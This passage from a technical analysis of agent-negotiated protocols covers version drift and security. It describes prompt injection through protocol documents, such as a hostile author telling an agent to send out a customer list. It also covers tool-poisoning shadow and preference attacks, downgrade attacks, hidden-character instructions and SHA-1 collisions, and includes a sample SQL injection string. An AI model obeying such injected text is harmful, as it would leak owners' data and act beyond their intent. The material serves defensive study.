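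If Bob goes offline, Alice may also take the document to another forecast service. The routine, database and model then all change, but the hash stays the same. Marro and colleagues present this reuse of the document as an advantage. They also claim that Agora is robust to changes in interfaces and members, but they report no trial in which an agent changed its code or data after an agreement.

### When a change is compatible

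A new version of a format is compatible with the old one if it meets two conditions. It accepts every message that was valid under the old version, and it gives each of those messages the same meaning. If V is the set of valid messages and μ(m) is the meaning of message m, then

V_old ⊆ V_new, and μ_new(m) = μ_old(m) for every m in V_old

Alice can test the first condition by running a new parser on stored messages. The second is harder to test because the parser returns 11 whether the number is a mean or a maximum.

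These conditions describe backward compatibility, which means an updated program can read messages from one that has not updated. Forward compatibility means an old program can read messages from an updated one. Alice and Bob need both, since agents with different owners rarely update at the same time. If Bob updates first, his new routine has to read Alice's requests in the old format, and her old routine has to read his replies in the new format.

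Engineers usually manage version drift with rules like those of Protocol Buffers, Google's binary message format. Its messages identify fields by number, and the *Language Guide (proto 3)* requires each number to be unique within a message. A new version can add a field under a new number, because older programs skip fields that aren't in their version of the format. It shouldn't reuse a deleted field's number, because an old program would read the new data as the old field. Developers therefore mark deleted numbers as reserved to prevent their reuse.

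Changing a field's type is also dangerous. *Disabling tags*, a section of a Packt programming handbook, describes a developer changing a field from a 32-bit to a 64-bit integer. When a new program sends 4,294,967,297, an old one keeps only the lowest 32 bits and reads 1, and neither program crashes.

Aalyria's *Backward Compatibility*, which gives the company's rules for its own interface, separates changes that break messages from changes that break only the source code of programs using them. In Protocol Buffers, renaming a field breaks only source code, because the messages don't contain field names. JSON messages do, so renaming `precipitation` in the weather protocol would break Alice's parser.

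The same rules treat removing a field as safe for messages, because older clients can keep sending it and newer servers will ignore it. That satisfies only the first condition. Suppose an early weather request had an optional `units` field and Bob later removed it. An old client could still ask for Fahrenheit and get Celsius without any error.

Optional fields with default values cause a similar problem. They let old and new programs exchange messages, because the receiver fills in whatever the sender left out, but the two programs may have different defaults. *protobuf更新Message原则*, a blog post by checkking that appears to reproduce older official guidance, explains that Protocol Buffers never sends default values, so the receiver uses the default from its own version. The post says changing a default is generally acceptable as long as developers remember this. Recent tests of agents' tools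 suggest that changing a default is riskier than the post implies.

### Two changes to the weather protocol

Suppose Bob's supplier starts reporting fog, and Bob wants to add "foggy" to the four permitted values of `weatherCondition`. The change looks backward compatible because an updated Alice could still read every old message, but if Bob updates first, Alice's old routine receives a fifth value. The result then depends on how her model wrote the code. A strict parser rejects the whole reply, including a valid temperature. A routine that checks for "rainy" and "snowy" and treats everything else as fine weather sends customers a forecast of a pleasant day. A routine that copies the word into its message still works.

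The change also slightly affects old messages. Under the first version, Bob had to describe a foggy day with one of four words, probably "cloudy". Under the new version, "cloudy" suggests no fog. If Alice compares this November with the last one, she may conclude that fog has become more common even if it hasn't. The change therefore strictly fails the second condition, though this would probably matter little to most tour operators.

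Changing from the daily mean to the daily maximum is worse. On a day with a mean of 11 and a high of 15, Bob used to send 11 and now sends 15. Every message keeps the same fields and types, so the first condition still holds, but the second fails on almost every reply. The document allows either reading, so Bob's model would find nothing to correct if it reread it.

Bob could make this change safely by leaving `temperature` unchanged and adding a field called `temperatureMax`. Old routines that ignore unknown fields would keep working. This only works if Bob knows about the change, and his supplier might not announce it.

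### Tool calls that change meaning

*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) studies this kind of failure in tools that use the Model Context Protocol. A program called the host shows a model each tool's name, description and input schema. The model replies with a tool name and arguments, and the host then chooses a running copy of the tool to carry out the call. The call doesn't identify which version of the tool the model read about. Before the call runs, someone may take an hour to approve it, or an operator may install a different release.

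Kim and Kang define a schema epoch as a tool's description together with the implementation and settings behind it. Schema-epoch drift occurs when a model forms a call under one epoch and the host runs it under another, where the same bytes have a different security effect.

Kim and Kang's clearest example is GitHub's tool server. When a call to create a repository omits the `private` field, version 1.4.0 makes the repository private, but version 1.3.0 makes it public. If a model writes the call after reading the 1.4.0 description and a 1.3.0 server runs it, code that should be private becomes public. Both versions accept the call as valid. They confirmed this with the real software, though they captured the requests locally and created no repositories.

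A call written for a newer version can reach an older server when an operator rolls back a faulty release or is halfway through an upgrade. Kim and Kang put two old and two new GitHub servers behind a program that distributed calls at random. Every time an old server received a call that a model had written for the new version, the call resulted in a request for a public repository. In another test, they held calls while a standard deployment tool rolled all the servers back to version 1.3.0, and every held call then resulted in a request for a public repository.

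Two pre-release versions of Microsoft's Azure server differed in the same way. When a call omitted one argument, the newer version disabled public network access and the older one enabled it. In both the GitHub and Azure cases, the tool's description changed along with its behaviour. In three other cases the relevant description stayed the same:

- An older release of a Git tool treated a crafted argument as a command option and wrote a file, while a newer release rejected it.
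- An older release of DBHub, a database tool, changed data in read-only mode, while a newer one refused.
- After a reconnection, OpenClaw, an agent system, answered a request for a task list with a task from a different session.

Agora would handle these two groups differently. Unlike ordinary tool calls, its messages carry the hash of a document. If the document specified the default for `private`, the two GitHub versions would have different documents, and the old server could reject a hash it didn't support. The hash would not help in the other three cases, or with Bob's switch from means to maximums.

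Kim and Kang also tested a complete system with a hosted model, using a made-up tool with an optional recipient. GPT-5.6 Sol formed a call without a recipient, relying on the default in the tool's description. While the call waited for permission, they changed the default, and the tool announced its new description. All 12 held calls ran with the new default. In six controls with no change or a compatible one, the calls behaved as originally described, and two stricter controls stopped the call. These 12 calls to one artificial tool show that the failure can happen in a real product, but not how often it does.

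In these tests, the delay was between forming a call and running it. Alice's requests reach Bob almost immediately, so they have little time to go stale. Her routine can still go stale in the same way, because her model read the document once and the routine may run for months.

### Tying a call to the version behind it

Kim and Kang's remedy is called formation-consistent dispatch. It works as follows:

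1. The host shows the model a tool and stores the exact description with a signed record of the implementation behind it.
2. When the model forms a call, the host attaches that record. It can also name one successor version, if a check shows that the successor would give this particular call only effects that its approval covers.
3. When the call is due to run, a gateway sends it to the original version if that version is still available.
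4. If the original has fully retired, the gateway may use the named successor. Without one, it refuses, and the model has to form a new call.
5. A last check just before the action confirms that the right program and settings are in place.

The set of versions allowed to run a call can shrink but never grow. If A₀ is the set that the host fixed when the model formed the call, and A(t) is what remains of it at time t, then

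A(t₂) ⊆ A(t₁) ⊆ A₀ whenever t₂ ≥ t₁

An operator who discovers a security hole can therefore stop waiting calls from using a version, but can't then approve a new version for those calls. In one experiment, waiting calls ran on the new version in all three trials when the host had recorded its certificate in advance. When the certificate arrived later, none of the waiting calls ran.

Step 2 checks each call individually because a new release may be safe for some calls and unsafe for others. For example, a call that includes `private: true` means the same under both GitHub versions. Kim and Kang had a model write calls of both kinds under 1.4.0, retired that version, and compared four policies for moving the calls to 1.3.0.

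| Policy | Calls with `private: true` completed | Calls without `private` completed | Public repositories requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run only on the original version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Refuse the other release for every call | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Accept the other release for every call | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

The new method completed the three safe calls and blocked the three unsafe ones, which then had to be reissued and approved again. The other safe policies blocked all six.

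This result depends on knowing what the successor will do. The method needs two relations to hold:

actual effects ⊆ predicted effects ⊆ permitted effects

Software checks the second. The first depends on a person who has reviewed the tool's source code and written a profile of how arguments lead to effects. If the reviewer overlooks an effect, the software will approve calls that cause it. Kim and Kang wrote four such profiles and applied them to 32 official releases. The profiles handled 29 without changes. The other three, all of DBHub, had a different code structure, so the system passed them to a human reviewer. They chose releases around known changes in behaviour, so 29 of 32 isn't a general success rate.

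The method also depends on the host keeping its records intact and on the operator listing every setting, feature flag and outside service that can affect what a call means. It would not detect drift through an unlisted setting. The overhead was well under a millisecond on a single machine. A version spread over several machines added about 10 milliseconds to a typical call and, with 32 requests at a time, had 63% of the throughput of an unprotected system.

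Alice and Bob would find this hard to copy, because Alice can't inspect Bob's code, settings or supplier. Bob could include a version label in each reply and promise to update it whenever something relevant changes. That would help with changes Bob knows about, if Bob is honest, but it wouldn't catch an unannounced change by the supplier.

Alice could more easily avoid relying on defaults. A request with `private: true` stayed private in every GitHub test, and a weather request could include `"statistic": "mean"`. This makes the intended meaning explicit, but Bob's routine could still ignore the field, and the request could still reach the wrong version. In one of Kim and Kang's controls, prompts got the model to give safe explicit arguments, yet 9 of 16 completed calls reached a different release from the one the model had read about.

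### When only the interface changes

In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) tested the opposite situation, where a tool's interface changes but its meaning doesn't. They put outdated examples in tool descriptions, renamed and reordered arguments, and added tools with overlapping descriptions. Their main model was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. Each change affected its accuracy on 300 dialogues as follows.

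| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| Argument names and order only | 76.7% | 76.0% |
| One extra tool only | 75.7% | 71.0% |
| All three | 76.3% | 71.3% |

Renaming arguments hardly mattered, because the model reads the current description before each call. A routine doesn't read it, so if Bob renames `temperature` to `temp`, Alice's code will fail on every reply until someone changes it, though the failure will at least be easy to notice.

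Chattopadhyay and colleagues then added a program that checks each call against the current schema and sends any errors back to the model for another attempt. With the changed interfaces, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 81.3% on the dialogues, and from 58.0% to 80.5% on 200 shorter tasks with heavier changes. Repeating the request helped much less, reaching 72.7% and 61.0% in separate runs. Part of the improvement came from correcting mistakes the model made even with the original interface.

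The checker flagged 20 of the 22 calls in the dialogues that were right before the changes and wrong afterwards, and all 45 such calls in the shorter tasks. These figures are high partly because the researchers kept the tools' meaning fixed, so most errors appeared as missing or misnamed parts of a call. The same checker would flag none of Bob's replies after a switch to daily maximums.

Most of this evidence comes from one family of models, and the problem may be smaller for better models. Even GPT-4o-mini, which is no longer a strong model, fell only from 86.5% to 84.0% on the shorter tasks. The researchers also designed the changes themselves. Of the 11 real changelog entries from Notion and Stripe that they compared with their own changes, six matched directly, three were close, and two were larger redesigns that the tests didn't cover.

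In *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are written procedures that an agent saves and reuses, for example to deploy a web service. Like a protocol document, a saved skill keeps the same text while the software it describes changes. The researchers looked for changes that had already happened and found at least one confirmed case of drift in 22 of 49 real skills.

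Their monitoring tool, SkillGuard, found 12 of those 22. It also flagged two skills that the researchers counted as false alarms, though a later review concluded that both were out of date. SkillGuard uses a model to decide which web addresses, versions and settings a skill depends on, then checks whether those have changed. For example, a version number may cause problems in an installation command but not in a comment. Ordinary checks without this step had a false-alarm rate of 40%. SkillGuard raised no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing important had changed.

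It was less good at finding every change. When Fan and colleagues gave it a list of known changes to match against each skill, it found 76% with the best model and 24% with the worst. With the best model, it found all the changed web addresses and version numbers, but only 60 to 67% of the deprecated features and the changes to configurations and schemas. It detected two of three changes to how a service authenticates users and repaired none of them.

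The 45% share of outdated skills would be a poor forecast of how many protocol documents become outdated. Skills often depend on many fast-changing software packages, and SkillGuard typically extracted 15 to 40 assumptions from each one. The weather protocol has only five fields and names no packages. The detection results are more relevant but discouraging. SkillGuard can look up a new package version in a public registry, but there is no public record of how Bob's supplier calculates a temperature.

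### Going back to an old document

Suppose Alice and Bob correct their protocol. The second version defines `temperature` as the daily high and specifies an error message for unknown places. It has a new hash, but the first version still exists in Alice's files, Bob's files and any database where they shared it. In the 100-agent demonstration by Marro and colleagues, a protocol database shared its documents with other databases after every ten queries. A third agent could find the first version in one of these databases, see that Bob still supports it, and start using it with all its ambiguities.

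*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* treats version drift as a security weakness. Agora lets agents accept the hashes of earlier documents, and no central body decides which document is current. The study rates Agora's risk during updates as high, partly because old documents can spread through the network and bring back insecure ways of communicating. The Agent Network Protocol provides version hints, but agents don't have to follow them. The ratings are based on the protocols' designs because there were too few public deployments to study actual incidents.

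An attacker could use an old document on purpose. If the second version of a payment format added a spending limit, a hostile sender could quote the first version's hash to avoid the limit. Honest agents can cause the same problem by rolling back a faulty release, as in the GitHub example. Permissions may also remain in force after the document under which an agent granted them is replaced, because Agora has no step that resets a session after an update.

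Alice can't tell from two hashes which document is newer, as she could from version numbers like 1.3.0 and 1.4.0. The newer document would have to state that it replaces the older one and give the older one's hash. Agora's preamble, which lists the hashes of other documents, would be a natural place for this.

### How an agent could retire a document

Kim and Kang's system retires tool versions in four stages, and Bob could do much the same with a protocol document.

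1. **Advertised.** Bob lists both documents at `/.wellknown` and accepts either.
2. **Hidden but valid.** Bob removes the old document from the list but still answers agents that use it.
3. **Draining.** Bob refuses new requests under the old document and finishes those already under way.
4. **Stale.** Bob rejects the old hash permanently and can delete the old routine.

The third stage makes little difference to a forecast, which takes one reply, but it matters more for a booking that takes several messages. Changing the rules halfway through a booking could leave a customer who has paid without a room. In Kim and Kang's system, a version can't become stale while the outcome of any call is uncertain, for instance because the connection failed before a reply arrived.

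Some software projects retire individual fields in a similar way. Cosmos SDK's *ADR 044*, a guideline for blockchain software, lets developers mark a Protocol Buffers field as deprecated. Programs may then change how they handle the field, even in ways that break the protocol. Aalyria uses the same mark to warn developers about planned removals. These warnings work if somebody reads the new definition, but Alice's routine was written from the old document and doesn't check for newer versions.

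Bob therefore needs a way to tell Alice that a document is about to expire. Agora's bare "rejected" status comes too late, and Bob can't add a notice to the old document without changing its hash, so the original text has to include the terms for retiring it.

One option is an expiry date, after which both agents must confirm the agreement or negotiate a new one. Given the cost of setting up the weather protocol, a busy pair could afford a monthly expiry, but it would be wasteful for a pair that exchanges one forecast a month. The protocol could also include an optional reply field in which Bob can give the hash of a replacement. This costs almost nothing, but the document must also require Alice's routine to pass the notice to her model, or the routine will probably ignore the field.

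## Protocol proposals as a route for prompt injection

If Bob's reply names a replacement for the weather protocol, Alice's model has to download and read a document that Bob chose. If Bob is hostile, he can add instructions unrelated to forecasts, such as one to send the customer list to another address. If the model follows them, the prompt injection has succeeded, possibly before Alice has any routine to run.

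Negotiated formats give an attacker far fewer chances to inject a prompt. When two agents talk in English, each model reads the other side's text in every exchange. With a routine, the model reads it only during negotiation and after a failure. In one use case that Marro and colleagues describe, Bob answers queries to a private database without calling the model or revealing how the database works. But a successful attack during negotiation can last longer, because its effects can end up in the code that handles every later message.

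### Instructions that belong in the document

A page about London's weather normally contains no instructions for an agent, so a filter can treat any command in it as suspect. But a protocol document consists largely of commands, and the agent should follow some of them, such as "Send the date as YYYY-MM-DD", even though they come from a stranger. A filter would therefore have to decide which instructions belong in a message format.

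Some injected instructions are easy to rule out, since a forecast protocol never requires a model to ignore its owner's rules or delete a file. Others look like ordinary requirements. Suppose Bob's document requires every request to include the customer's name and booking number. A hotel would need these details but a weather service would not, and the requirement would be worded the same way for both. If Bob runs a weather service, Alice's model could read the document correctly, write a correct routine, and still leak personal data with every request. Spotting the problem requires information about what the task needs and what Alice's owner would allow.

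Security engineers call an agent in Alice's position a confused deputy. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) describes a confused deputy as a legitimate intermediary that is led to act beyond the original intent. Bob cannot access Alice's bookings himself, so he tries to use her access through his text.

Encrypting the connection doesn't help, because the hostile text comes from the other agent. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) assumes secure connections and examines the remaining failures. In one class of failure, outside content or a description of another agent's capabilities enters the text a model reads and influences its later tool calls. Researchers have seen this pattern in real applications.

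### Where hostile text can enter

Negotiations in both Agora and the Agent Network Protocol begin with free text. In the Agent Network Protocol, as Chang and colleagues describe it, the receiving model is given its own agent's capabilities along with the stranger's request. An agent may not have sought the negotiation. In the 100-agent trial of Agora, a server required one from whichever assistant sent it the tenth English query.

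Long negotiations may add to the danger. *The AAM/5C Model* lists the threat of behavioural drift, in which an agent under sustained pressure gradually departs from its explicit instructions. Information can also leak. Bob could ask which database Alice uses, supposedly to pick a convenient format, and her model might answer.

Alice then fetches the document. She may look for it somewhere other than the addresses Bob gives, but if he has just written it, his copy is probably the only one.

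A protocol document's short description can carry an injection even if Alice never adopts the document. For the 100-agent trial, Marro and colleagues let documents include a name or summary so that agents could quickly pick out suitable ones, but they left open whether this should become part of the standard. A hostile author could put instructions in the summary, or write a flattering one to get the document chosen. Checking whether existing protocols would fit was one of the trial's larger costs, so the models were reading other agents' documents fairly often.

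A document's preamble can also refer to other documents, so a reviewer who reads only the main document may not notice that one of the others is malicious.

Shared databases can spread a hostile document to agents that have never dealt with its author. In the trial, the second of the three databases exchanged documents with the first and the third, so a document could reach all three in two steps. Marro and colleagues don't describe any review of the documents agents submitted, and they didn't test a hostile one.

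Suppose 100 agents read such a document and each has a 1% chance of obeying it. If the agents' responses are independent, the chance that at least one obeys is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The 1% is an assumption. Agents on the same model would probably obey or refuse together, so it is less likely that any would obey, but if any did, many would obey at once.

### Measured attacks on tool descriptions

The closest measurements concern tool poisoning in the Model Context Protocol, where an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark for this attack, credits the name to the security company Invariant Labs. The model treats the malicious instruction as a required step in using the tool. A hostile protocol document would have to do something similar, since a model also reads the document before it starts work and expects it to contain steps.

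*MCPXKIT* (2025) tested several such attacks, with ten runs in each case. In a shadow attack, the description of one tool changes how the agent uses another, harmless tool. In a preference attack, the description claims that its tool is the best one available. Both succeeded more than 70% of the time. These rates are rough, because an attack that succeeds in eight of ten runs could have a true success rate anywhere from about 50 to 95%. Models have changed a lot since 2025, so the current rates could be quite different.

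The shadow attack is more worrying for negotiated formats than the preference attack, which corresponds to the flattering summary. If Alice's model has two protocol documents in its context, a malicious one about weather could affect how it implements a legitimate one about hotel bookings.

An attacker probably can't just paste a known injection into a protocol document, but could write one for the purpose. *MCPTox* reports that standard attack texts, written for the content that tools return, became much less effective when moved into tool descriptions. *MCP-ITP* (2026) cites the same kind of drop and concludes that tool poisoning is a separate and harder problem. It also mentions an earlier system that automatically generates poisoned tool packages, which make agents send wrong parameters or misread results. An attacker can therefore deliberately cause the kind of silent failure that Alice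 and Bob might suffer by accident.

A model usually has a tool's description in view whenever it might call the tool, while Alice's model may read Bob's protocol document only once or twice, so an attack in the document has fewer chances to work. But if one succeeds, Alice's routine could carry out the result thousands of times without a model checking it.

Agents that talk to each other face similar threats. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025) lists possible attacks, including forged agent cards (the descriptions in which Agent2Agent programs advertise their abilities) and injections that travel from one agent's output into the next agent's input. The list doesn't show how often these attacks succeed. There seems to be no public report of a real attack through a negotiated protocol document, but that is weak evidence of safety because so few agents use these documents.

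### How a threat-modelling study rated Agora

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, by Zeynab Anbiaee and colleagues, compares the Model Context Protocol, Agent2Agent, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol. The study follows a risk-assessment guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The researchers identified threat sources (attackers, compromised agents and accidents) and twelve weaknesses, then rated each weakness's likelihood L and impact I from 1 to 3. The risk is

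R = L × I

A score of 1 or 2 is low, 3 or 4 is medium, and 6 or 9 is high. The twelve weaknesses and the reasons for Agora's ratings are below.

| Stage | Weakness | Reason given for Agora |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Weak identity checks | Agents declare their own identities, and proof is optional |
| Creation | Unprotected registration files | Someone could alter negotiation details unnoticed |
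| Creation | Names that can collide | Agents name themselves |
| Creation | No baseline security policy | Community moderation is inconsistent |
| Operation | Components of unknown origin | Agora does not enforce the integrity of documents |
| Operation | Poor control over shared data | Negotiation in English leaks metadata |
| Operation | Excessive privileges | Temporary privileges may outlast the negotiation |
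| Operation | No limits on use | Generating routines can overload an agent |
| Update | Old credentials stay valid | Delegated roles persist until an agent revokes them |
| Update | No protection against rollback | Agents may accept the hashes of earlier documents |
| Update | Unverified updates | Documents have no end-to-end signatures |
| Update | Uncontrolled dependencies | Versions of a document can diverge |

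Anbiaee and colleagues rate Agora as high-risk overall during operation, mainly because its agents negotiate documents while running. They rate Agent2Agent as less risky, and the Agent Network Protocol as generally less risky still because its agents have cryptographic identities. They also point out that Agora's designers assumed cooperative agents and defined no threat model.

These ratings are expert judgements based on reading specifications, and small differences of opinion can change them. If a manipulated document has an impact of 3, a likelihood of 2 makes the risk high and a likelihood of 1 makes it medium. Anyone who thinks Agora's hash check makes tampering unlikely would therefore rate this weakness one category lower. Prompt injection isn't one of the twelve weaknesses, although unverified documents would make it easier. The study gives good reasons to distrust a stranger's document,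 but it doesn't estimate how often a model would follow instructions in one.

The study's only experiment concerns the Model Context Protocol. The researchers set up a legitimate payment server and a hostile one that offered a tool with the same name, then asked a client program to authorise a payment through the bank-approved provider. When the client took the first matching tool, it chose the hostile server in all 100 trials if that server was listed first and in none if it was listed second. When the client scored tool descriptions against the task, it chose a hostile tool with more convincing trust cues in all 100 trials. When the descriptions were identical and the client broke ties at random, it chose the hostile tool in 52 trials.

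These numbers mostly follow from the selection rules, since a coin toss would also pick the wrong server about half the time. But they show that the Model Context Protocol does nothing to prevent the mix-up. Anbiaee and colleagues say that the scenario doesn't apply directly to the other three protocols. In Agora, two documents with the same name would have different hashes, so a program couldn't confuse them once it had chosen one. Alice's model would still have to choose between them, and a hostile author could fill the summary with the same kind of trust cues.

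### What the hash check proves

Agora only partly enforces document integrity. In the implementation Marro and colleagues describe, the receiver checks a downloaded document's hash before storing it. Their formal specification omits this step, and an agent without the document just fetches it. A developer who worked only from the specification could therefore leave out the check.

Even if an agent checks a document's hash, an attacker can still send it a hostile document. Bob can write the document, compute its hash correctly, and send Alice both. Her check will pass because the document matches the hash.

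The study's warning about spoofed updates also needs qualification. An agent that requests a document by its old hash won't accept an edited text, so the attacker has to persuade it to adopt the new hash, perhaps by posing as the original author. Agora makes this fairly easy, because agents don't have to prove their identities and the documents carry no signatures. The warning that someone could alter a negotiation unnoticed is less convincing when two agents connect directly over HTTPS, which detects changes in transit, than when another program relays or stores their messages.

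### Collisions in SHA-1

The 2024 specification names each document by its SHA-1 hash, which is 160 bits long. With a good hash function, it is infeasible to find any two texts with the same hash. According to *Crypto.Hash package*, in the documentation for the Python cryptography library PyCryptodome, an n-bit hash is at most as secure as an encryption key of n/2 bits. An attacker can find two matching texts by hashing about 2^(n/2) of them. Even a perfect 160-bit hash would therefore provide only 80 bits of security.

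SHA-1 does not meet that requirement. Python's documentation lists it among algorithms with known collision weaknesses, and PyCryptodome's *SHA-1* page warns against using it in new designs. The page also warns about length-extension attacks, but these matter when the hashed text includes a secret, and protocol documents are public.

To exploit a collision, the attacker has to prepare both texts. Bob could write a harmless weather protocol and a hostile one with the same hash. After a reviewer approves the harmless version, Bob serves the hostile one to Alice from an address in `protocolSources`, and her hash check passes. He couldn't use a collision to replace a document that Alice had written alone, because he would have to match a hash he hadn't influenced. Known methods of producing collisions leave blocks of random-looking data in both files. A person would probably notice these in a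 short text, but a model might ignore them.

It is unclear whether Agora still uses SHA-1. The project's page for its Python library doesn't name a hash function, so the 2024 specification remains the best guide. *Self-Evolving Agent Communication Protocols* (Emilov, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, presents DelftClaw, a similar design in which agents pass protocol documents directly to one another and compile them into code. The prototype also uses SHA-1, because its networking library requires 20-byte identifiers. Emilov says a real deployment must switch to a stronger function such as SHA-256.

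Switching to a secure hash would be fairly easy, since the main inconvenience is renaming every existing document, but it would only prevent collisions. Emilov argues that with a secure hash, a recipient can trust a fetched document because of its name, whoever sends it. That is true only in the sense that the recipient gets the document it asked for, which can still be hostile if Bob supplied the name.

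### Signatures and known authors

A digital signature would fill part of this gap. It combines a hash with a public-key algorithm, so Alice can verify that the holder of a particular key approved a particular text. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* recommends using signatures to defend against poisoned schemas and allowlists of agents to defend against malicious newcomers.

*The AAM/5C Model* explains that signatures don't protect against a legitimate key holder who signs a malicious policy, because the program that enforces policies can't distinguish that policy from a good one. The paper suggests dual control, where different people hold the keys and more than one has to approve. A signed protocol document has the same weakness, even when the signer is honest. An honest company's agent could fall for an injection while drafting a protocol and then sign the result.

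This limits Alice to documents from authors she already has reason to trust, which rules out most first contacts between strangers. A trusted reviewer could sign other people's documents, but agents would then depend on the kind of central authority Agora tries to avoid.

### Proposals with little or no free text

Alice could instead accept proposals only as a form. Each field would have a name, a type, a permitted range, and a unit from a fixed list, and ordinary code would reject anything else before it reached a model. If the code also restricted the field names, an attacker would have almost nowhere to put instructions. A check against her owner's privacy rules could catch a request for the customer's name.

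However, the form can express only what its designer anticipated. If it has no entry for "forecast high, local time", the agents have to fall back on an ambiguous `temperature` field. This approach therefore works best for common tasks with settled vocabularies, where agents least need to negotiate.

DelftClaw compromises by giving its documents a fixed layout of eight sections, including typed messages and worked examples, while still using prose to describe how to handle each message. An agent adopts a document only if the code generated from it reproduces all the examples. In Emilov's tests with three Claude models, all 360 programs compiled from four prepared documents passed this check. The rate was 84 to 89% for documents that the models had designed or extended themselves, so a strict layout and a compulsory check would reject some benign proposals.

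Emilov also tested whether separately compiled programs behaved alike, which is relevant to the earlier question of whether two models read a document the same way. For the model-written documents, two programs from the same model agreed in 79 to 96% of pairs, depending on the protocol. Programs from different models agreed in 76 to 92% of pairs on the three simpler protocols, but in only 24% on file transfer. One model wrote each document alone, so these were not negotiated formats in the full sense.

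None of this protects the model that reads the prose. The layout check confirms that the required sections are present, but one of them could still contain hostile instructions. The tests included awkward inputs but not attempts to break out of the restrictions on the generated code.

An attacker may also try to persuade an agent to abandon a strict format. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) warns of downgrade attacks on the Agent Network Protocol, in which a hostile agent cites compatibility to justify switching from structured JSON to unstructured text. The paper describes mechanisms for enforcing minimum security standards during negotiation as unexplored. Alice could guard against this attack by setting her minimum standard in ordinary code that her model can't override, but she would then lose some honest counterparts that support only English.

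### Keeping the reader away from the tools

If Alice needs the flexibility of proposals written in prose, she can give them to a separate model that has no access to tools, the customer list or the network. That model fills in a fixed form, and only the form reaches the rest of her system. An injection could still make the model recommend a bad protocol or fill in the wrong unit, but it couldn't make the model send an email. Because the model couldn't query her database, a more trusted component would have to check proposed fields against the database afterwards.

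CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, takes this separation further. One model sees only the owner's request and writes a program with all the steps. A second model, with no tools, extracts values from outside text. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the owner's policies before each action. Outside text can therefore change a value, such as a date, but can't add a step.

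This approach works better for using an agreed format than for adopting one. For the weather protocol, the steps are obvious from the owner's request, and the document only needs to supply field names and units. But a booking protocol may specify when to reserve, when to pay and what to do after a cancellation, and the planning model has to get those steps from the stranger's document. Alice's owner could approve a few standard sequences in advance, but the agents could then negotiate only the details within them. CaMeL's evaluation used general agent tasks, so its results don't show how well it would handle protocol documents.

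An injection can still do harm through a reader without tools if that reader also writes the routine, because Alice will run the code it writes. She needs to restrict that code separately, for instance by running it in a sandbox.

### Asking a person

Human approval can fail because the reviewer may not see everything the model reads. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the Model Context Protocol, describes instructions in tool descriptions that reviewers can't see. The interface may not display the full description, or an attacker may use zero-width spaces, look-alike letters or characters that reverse the direction of text. The same techniques would work in a protocol document. The reviewer therefore needs to see exactly the text that the model will receive, with unusual characters removed or marked, along with every document it refers to.

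A person reviewing a proposed protocol has to judge whether each requirement suits the task. Someone who runs guided tours would probably question why a weather service needs booking numbers, but might miss a subtle problem in a payment protocol. Reviewers who get many requests may also start approving them without reading them.

Requiring human approval works against Agora's aim of letting agents set up formats with almost no human help. The hash reduces the number of reviews, because one approval can cover every later use of the same text if the hash function resists collisions. A ten-minute review of a weather protocol would cost far more than the 4 cents that Alice and Bob spent on setting it up, so it makes sense only if they expect to use the protocol for a long time. The same review is a small expense for a protocol that can spend customers' money.

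## Running code that another agent proposed or shaped

A person who approves a protocol document approves its text, not the code that the agents then run. A counterpart can influence what that code does in three ways, and refusing to run code from other agents prevents only the first. First, Bob might supply the code himself, for instance as a ready-made parser for his format. Second, Alice's model might write the code from a document that Bob wrote. Third, an agent's own code might turn the data in a message into a database query or system command, which lets the sender decide part of what the machine does.

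Agora and the Agent Network Protocol normally have each agent write its own code, but an agent can still end up running code it didn't write. Marro and colleagues encourage programmers to provide existing implementations of standard protocols so that models don't have to rewrite them. In one of their use cases, a data provider turns Alice's request into a routine "and sends it back to Alice". "It" probably means the data, but a developer could think it means the routine.

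| Possible harm | Alice runs Bob's code | Alice's model writes a routine from Bob's document | Bob's routine puts Alice's data into a query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files and credentials | reads any file or password the agent can read | opens whatever file name a reply contains | returns other clients' records |
| Network calls | sends data to any address | fetches a link that Bob put in a reply | happens only if the database can open outside connections |
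| Endless loops | loops on purpose | retries forever when there is no forecast | starts a search that takes hours |
| Memory | fills it on purpose | loads a reply of any size | loads a century of records at once |
| Unwanted dependencies | brings packages of Bob's choice | installs a package that the document names | none |

### Turning a message into a database query

In the private-database use case from Marro and colleagues, Bob turns the JSON he receives from Alice directly into a query. They don't specify how his routine does this. Suppose it builds the query in SQL, a common database language, by pasting the place name between quotation marks:

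```
SELECT day, rain FROM records
WHERE client = 'alice' AND place = 'London'
```

If Alice sends `London' OR '1'='1` as the place, the quotation mark after "London" ends the text early and the rest becomes part of the query. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every client's records. This attack, called SQL injection, works even though Bob has accepted no code from Alice and her message is valid JSON with text in the right field.

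The same flaw can affect honest senders. A request for King's Lynn contains an apostrophe, so the query breaks and Bob's routine raises an error. Tests that use only London and New York would miss the error.

The remedy is a parameterised query. Bob's routine sends the database a fixed query with placeholders, `WHERE client = ? AND place = ?`, and passes the two values separately. The database treats each value only as data, so it looks for a place literally called `London' OR '1'='1` and finds none, while a search for King's Lynn works normally. A similar remedy for system commands is to pass each argument separately instead of building one line of text for the command interpreter.

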